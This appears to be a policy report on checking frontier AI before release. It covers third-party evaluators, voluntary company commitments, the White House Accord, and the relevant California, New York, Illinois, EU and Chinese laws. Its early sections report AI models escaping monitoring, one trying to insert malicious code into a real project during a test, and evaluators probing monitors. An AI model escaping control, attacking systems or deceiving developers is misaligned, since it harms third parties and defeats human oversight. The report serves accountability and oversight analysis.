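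OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the Hugging Face test. Testers have a good reason to remove a model's refusals, but that reason doesn't justify removing the monitoring. Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring the company uses on public versions. Keeping monitoring on is not enough by itself, since OpenAI's failed to flag what its models were doing.

Outside evaluators also risk having a model attack real systems during a test. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI test. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. In August, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties.

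A test before release can come too late to prevent harm, or can itself cause harm. Companies need to assess the risk of the test itself, including what the model could reach, who is monitoring it, and how fast they could shut it down. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training, according to Axios. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, supports earlier tests, tighter containment and monitoring, but doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter than its builders.

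The incidents also raise doubts about published results. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how the companies use their models. If a system card describes a model with its safeguards on, but staff have been running it without them for weeks, the card leaves out the period when the model may have been most dangerous.

### How independent are they?

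METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. It can afford to work without payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as it announced in August. Access gives the companies more leverage than money does. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

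Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those companies' employees also have desks. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this too, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The field is so small that some overlap is hard to avoid, but an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

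Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But a company that picks its evaluators can still favour agreeable ones. A stronger remedy would be for governments to guarantee access and help pay for the work. Anthropic aims to have a proposal on this by 15 December, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators written into law. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted evidence. Legislators could then see the full assessment, and Anthropic's competitors wouldn't see it if the legislators kept it confidential.

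### Too few testers and unsettled methods

Even a well-funded evaluator can't test everything. Six METR employees are a small team for a company that builds several models at once, and good tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

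More money and more evaluators would help, but results from more groups using different methods would be hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point at a conference in October, EconoTimes reported. She added that outsiders may need a model's weights to reproduce a test, and that software around a weaker model can make it outperform a stronger one. Evaluators who test only the model could therefore rank two products in the wrong order. Shared test protocols would make results easier to compare, as long as developers don't train their models to pass the tests.

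The biggest difficulty is the lack of an agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could disagree, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

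Cotra offers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example. It left out the prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR's assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after her essay, fell short of that standard. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

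## What have companies promised governments?

Outside evaluators can work inside an AI company only if it agrees, and the US government has also relied mostly on companies' agreement. Since 2023, leading developers have promised governments that they will test models before release, publish safety frameworks and let auditors check their controls, but none of these promises carries a penalty for breaking it.

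### Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to have staff and outsiders red-team models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and harm to society. The others covered sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on models, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

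The promises didn't cover every model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a cheaper and somewhat weaker model without the promised tests. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for not publishing a separate safety report on GPT-4.1.

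The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The White House created no way to monitor whether they did. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that point. This is a much stronger commitment than a promise to run tests, but each company decides for itself what is intolerable.

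By METR's count, twelve companies had frameworks at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, so eight of the 20 signatories had none. SaferAI found that even companies with frameworks poorly define how much risk they would accept, which weakens the promise to stop. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google said it was keeping its promises, and the commitments are worded so loosely that it is hard to prove either side wrong.

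### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements.

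The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The averages hide large differences between promises:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
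| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell. Every company, for example, tells customers what its models can do, because customers want to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed for every danger on the list. Google and Inflection were the only companies credited with empowering their trust and safety teams, partly because they had made those teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process.

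The lowest average for any commitment was 17%, for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the 11 also do little model development, so the commitment suited them badly. The 92% average for labelling AI-generated content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The average among the eight that do make them was 84%.

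A yes-or-no score also doesn't show whether a test was thorough or rushed. OpenAI met all three indicators for red-teaming in a period that included GPT-4o, even though its own staff described that model's tests for catastrophic risks as "squeezed". OpenAI had promised to test its models but hadn't promised to spend a set amount of time on the tests, so rushing them didn't break its commitment.

The study also does not show that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI spent six months or more on testing and other safety work for GPT-4 before it made any commitments to the White House. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, had an average score of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Large developers may have scored well because they took their promises seriously, or because they had more money and would have done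 much of this work anyway.

### An order without a licence

Trump began his second term by trying to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that his White House was now preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had accelerated this change.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, which doesn't require developers to get a licence, permit or any other clearance before releasing a model.

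The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as the bodies responsible. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and can then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days.

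Accounts differ on when those 30 days fall. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts them before a model's broader release. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, puts them before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Under the Examiner's account, the period would never have applied to a model like Mythos Preview, which went to partners on 7 April and never went on general sale. Under Cooley's, officials could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

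Either way, the government gets at most a month, and might take only a day or two. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

A developer that refuses access faces no formal penalty. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, points out that in June the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center calls this an implicit threat to other developers and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that don't do as it asks.

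If the Center is right, we can learn little from companies' cooperation about how well voluntary promises work. The government would also have real power over releases without published rules on when it will use that power. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, the White House went over the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration reportedly planned to show the details only to a select group of companies that might take part (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible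 Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the test questions, developers could train their models on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But it could hide the questions and still publish the procedure, including who sees the model, how officials protect it and what they do if they find a danger. A small developer needs to know these things before it can decide whether to take part.

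Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell whether a model has gone through the framework unless the developer or the government announces it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, but the framework wasn't ready then. The delay to GPT-6 Astra would have left time for a government review, but OpenAI attributed the delay to its own safety testing.

### The White House Accord

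On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. "Super intelligence" in the Accord's name refers to AI in general, not only to machines that are smarter than people. Trump ordered the government the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

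Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
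3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The layers could help with an escape like that of OpenAI's models that summer, which staff missed for weeks. Under the Accord, monitoring should raise an alarm when a model escapes. The internal team could stage a harmless escape to test this, and an outside evaluator could try to get past the monitoring, much as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. If managers then put off the repairs for a launch, the directors would hear about it from someone else.

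That direct line to the board would be new at many companies, judging by SaferAI's low scores for internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this direct line as the source of an internal auditor's independence.

The layers check whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer whose own rules required one week of testing could pass every check after one week. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made this objection to the BBC, saying that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that Weatherall called it "deeply unimpressive".

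The Accord sets no consequences for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Anthropic has since brought METR into its offices, a visible step toward outside checks. But Amodei had promised this separately, so Anthropic might have done it without the Accord.

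### What a voluntary promise is worth

Governments can get promises quickly. The six companies accepted the Accord's checks without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Promises are also easier to revise than statutes, which matters when testers keep running out of tests that are hard enough. Wang and colleagues add that promises let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries.

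A public promise may also build trust between rivals, especially if outside auditors confirm that the companies are keeping the promise. Askell and colleagues think cooperation needs this trust, but trust does not always prevent a race. In Gan's model, labs under the Accord still raced because nothing limited their speed.

Promises can later become legal standards. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the White House commitments and testing by the government's CAISI as a basis for federal rules. In Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, lawyers suggest that taking part in the review sought by the June order may become an industry norm. American courts can treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a company that skipped a common test might find it harder to defend itself after an accident.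 A weak norm could instead help a careless company argue that it did what everyone else did.

The main objection is that companies are most likely to break promises when keeping them is expensive. Suppose a company would lose $200 million in business if the public learned that it had skipped a promised test, and there is a one-in-four chance of that happening. Its expected loss from skipping the test is $50 million, so if it cared only about money, it would keep the promise only if the resulting delay cost less than that. If an auditor were certain to expose the company, the expected loss would rise to $200 million, and it would accept a longer delay. But it would still break the promise if the delay cost $400 million, which might happen if a rival were about to launch.

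The scores for the 2023 commitments only partly support this objection. Companies could show more evidence of keeping easy promises than demanding ones, but they also had good reasons to keep some of the demanding work secret. OpenAI's postponed releases in 2026 show that a company will sometimes accept a costly delay that no promise to a government required, at least while politicians are watching. There is also little evidence on whether binding rules work better, because most are so new.

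Promises can do harm if they make people think a company has changed when it hasn't. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done to meet each part and what they would have done anyway. For the Accord, each of the six companies would publish its report by the end of March 2027.

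## What does the law require before release?

A company can be fined for breaking a law, but not for breaking the White House Accord. How well a law prevents hasty releases depends on what it requires. Some laws require a developer to publish an assessment of its model, and a company that tested for only a week can comply by describing that week honestly. Others require the assessment to meet a set standard, so a regulator can object that a week was too short. The strictest require the developer to get approval from someone outside the company before release.

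California, New York and Illinois have frontier model laws that mainly require companies to publish information. The European Union's AI Act sets standards for the assessment itself and requires outside approval for some products. China comes close to requiring approval for every chatbot a company offers to the public.

### California's SB 53

California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

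The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would therefore be exempt from the most important duties.

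SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
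- evading the control of its developer or user.

The health insurer's plan for the medical chatbot would not come near this definition.

Information doesn't count towards the risk if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion for information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. It may still write a comparison with rivals into its own safety framework, since the law lets each company choose its own thresholds.

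Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card. A delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now probably break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. But SB 53 sets no minimum number of tests or days of testing, and a company that used no outside evaluators only has to disclose that fact.

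SB 53 also makes some of a company's own promises enforceable, which may be its most powerful feature. Each large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a rule the day before a launch and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

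A vague framework is also hard to violate. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was largely about what the framework meant. Only California's Attorney General can take such a case to court.

Part of the law applies before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't see these summaries. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. An engineer in such a job who objected to selling Claude Mythos Preview to everyone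 would have had more protection under this provision than under Anthropic's own reporting procedure.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. It excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue about each of these conditions.

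The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in under 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. If a rival is about to launch, a company is unlikely to delay its own release to avoid a fine of this size, though the loss of trust from a state lawsuit could harm it much more. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

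### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the bill as part of a shift by the states from liability towards transparency, driven partly by the controversy over SB 1047.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York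 Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires almost the same report at release as SB 53 does. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law also bars a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, big owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The state's Department of Financial Services might eventually ask for more, because it can require additional information and has broad power to write rules.

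Illinois has a similar filing requirement and was the first state to also require an outside audit. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, but the company can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

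The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and has working internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have enough power. That would address a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' documents. But the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, and the audit isn't tied to a release. At its autumn 2026 pace, OpenAI would make about 19 launches or updates between audits.

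The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 but does not require companies to have a framework until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2028 as the starting date for the release reports. The statute sets no separate date for them, so a cautious company might begin a year earlier.

John Bailey defends the states' general approach in *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since a law requiring the company's suite of research tests would soon have mandated tests that were too easy. But under a transparency mandate, a company can still test less when a rival is close, as long as it describes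 what it did.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have two extra years to comply for models that were already on the market.

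The Act requires the developer to do the work as well as describe it, but it doesn't set a number of days or name particular tests. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

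Under the code's safety chapter, developers examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer must do the following:

1. Define in advance what level of risk it will accept.
2. Test the model and estimate the risk.
3. Add safeguards where the risk is too high.
4. Put the model on the market only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
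5. Give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision.

Independent evaluators normally have to take part. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does in its own framework, but it now has to defend that choice to a regulator, who may see evidence that the public doesn't.

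The developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's agreement. If the Commission thinks the assessment was poor, it acts after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled, though a recall can't retrieve weights people have already downloaded.

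The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California. A developer considering skipping a week of tests would have to take such a fine seriously if it expected the Commission to find out.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

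The AI Act also regulates systems according to what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit, and pricing health insurance. These rules cover many of the harms that company ethics reviews address but American frontier laws leave out.

The supplier of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for the life of the product. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also set measures and thresholds, then test the system against them before selling it. Microsoft's 2022 impact assessment template included no such thresholds.

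The system must then pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, the supplier does this itself and signs a declaration. An outside body has to check some biometric systems and many products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. The medical chatbot would probably count as a medical device, in which case its maker would have to wait for a certificate.

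Some organisations must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life or health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a national authority, but don't need its permission.

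If the health insurer used AI to set premiums based on patients' conversations, it would have to make this assessment and consider the patients as well as the chatbot's accuracy. A private landlord's software for ranking repairs would probably fall outside the list, even though a mistake could injure a tenant.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. A company that had rushed to comply by the original date would have spent money earlier than its slower competitors had to.

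### China's security assessment

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company or university develops and uses without offering them to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The procedure is officially a filing, but regulators can test the service and ask for changes before accepting it, so it works much like an approval. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

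A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks that providers should test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider also has to examine its training data. It prepares at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable.

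Two further tests measure how often the model refuses to answer. It should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second test discourages providers from making a model safe by having it refuse almost everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

These tests are more specific than anything in American or European law, but they mostly concern what a model says. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which would be far too many if the questions were about making a virus. The tests would also show little about whether a model can break into computers or escape its developer's control. China therefore has the strongest check before release but uses it largely for purposes other than preventing these dangers, including censoring political speech, which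 democracies should not do.

| Law | Who is covered | What is due before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (publish) | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Public report with risk summaries, at release at the latest | Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
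| New York, RAISE Act (publish) | As in California | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (publish, with yearly audit) | As in California | As in New York | Independent auditor; state emergency agency; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
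| EU, systemic-risk models (assess) | Developers of general-purpose models, normally above $10^{25}$ operations | Evaluation and risk reduction; Model Report under the code | European Commission | 3% of revenue or €15 million | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems (assess; approval for some) | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes or in regulated products | Risk management, conformity assessment, sometimes a rights assessment | Usually the supplier; an outside body for some products; national authorities | 3% of revenue or €15 million | December 2027 and August 2028 |
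| China (close to approval) | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and accepted filing | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | August 2023 |

### Should Washington have a veto?

No federal law requires a review of frontier models before release, and the June executive order made government access voluntary. Several proposals in Congress would go further. One bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given it access to models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it in September 2026.

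Requiring 45 days of access could delay a release by fewer than 45 days. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners got it, so if a board had received the model on the first of those days, the rule would have delayed the partners' access by only three days. The delay would be much longer for a company that wanted to sell a model as soon as it was finished. If a launch were delayed by the full 45 days, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizons of the best models elsewhere would grow by a factor of about 1.3 during the delay.

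Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would get. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

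A power to block releases is weaker than a licence requirement in one important respect, because a company can release its model while officials are still deciding instead of having to wait for their approval. An agency with too few testers would therefore let most models through. The power is also of little use unless officials see the model early enough to find the danger, so the senators' dispute over who should run the tests matters. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz favoured "independent judges".

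Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) explains that NIST would set standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that government experts could test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups could test whether models deceive their operators. This division is sensible because only the weapons tests are likely to need classified information. The framework leaves penalties to be decided later.

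In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require safety reports before new frontier models are released and have CAISI license private organisations to audit developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as an attempt to turn the three states' rules into federal law, with additions. The draft would therefore mainly create a duty to publish, backed by stronger audits.

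Amodei proposed in November that a law on frontier AI should rest on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" and control how fast the frontier advances. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The last two principles go beyond the laws above because they would limit development itself, not just check its results. He still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

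On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from doing further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

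The plaintiffs face a difficult case. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, but the catastrophe the leaders warn about has not happened. A judge might also be reluctant to settle the question because the legislature recently passed a law on it that requires only transparency. If the suit survives the early stages, though, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents about testing and launch dates, which could be useful even if they lose.

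### Objections to mandatory review

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued broadly against heavy regulation in his testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He warned that states were importing "European-style technocratic" policies, which he thought could profoundly affect competitiveness, national security, growth and small businesses. The existing state laws partly address this objection by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the work. Larger companies already write the kind of report the laws require, so the requirement adds little work. Waiting for permission to release a model could be a much greater burden, especially if the agency that grants it is short of staff.

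Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against a long mandatory delay than against a duty to publish. A three-day delay for review would hardly change who leads, but a six-month delay might. Chinese companies also face a check before they can offer a chatbot at home, although it does little to slow dangerous research. An American law could cover Chinese services sold in the United States, but it would be much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no American office. That developer might gain customers while American companies waited.

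Any mandatory review also needs a definition of the models it covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden relatively harmless models. A narrow one could miss dangerous models. A fixed computing threshold can cause both problems, because it is based on the computing power used in training rather than on what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less. California has partly prepared for this by requiring officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

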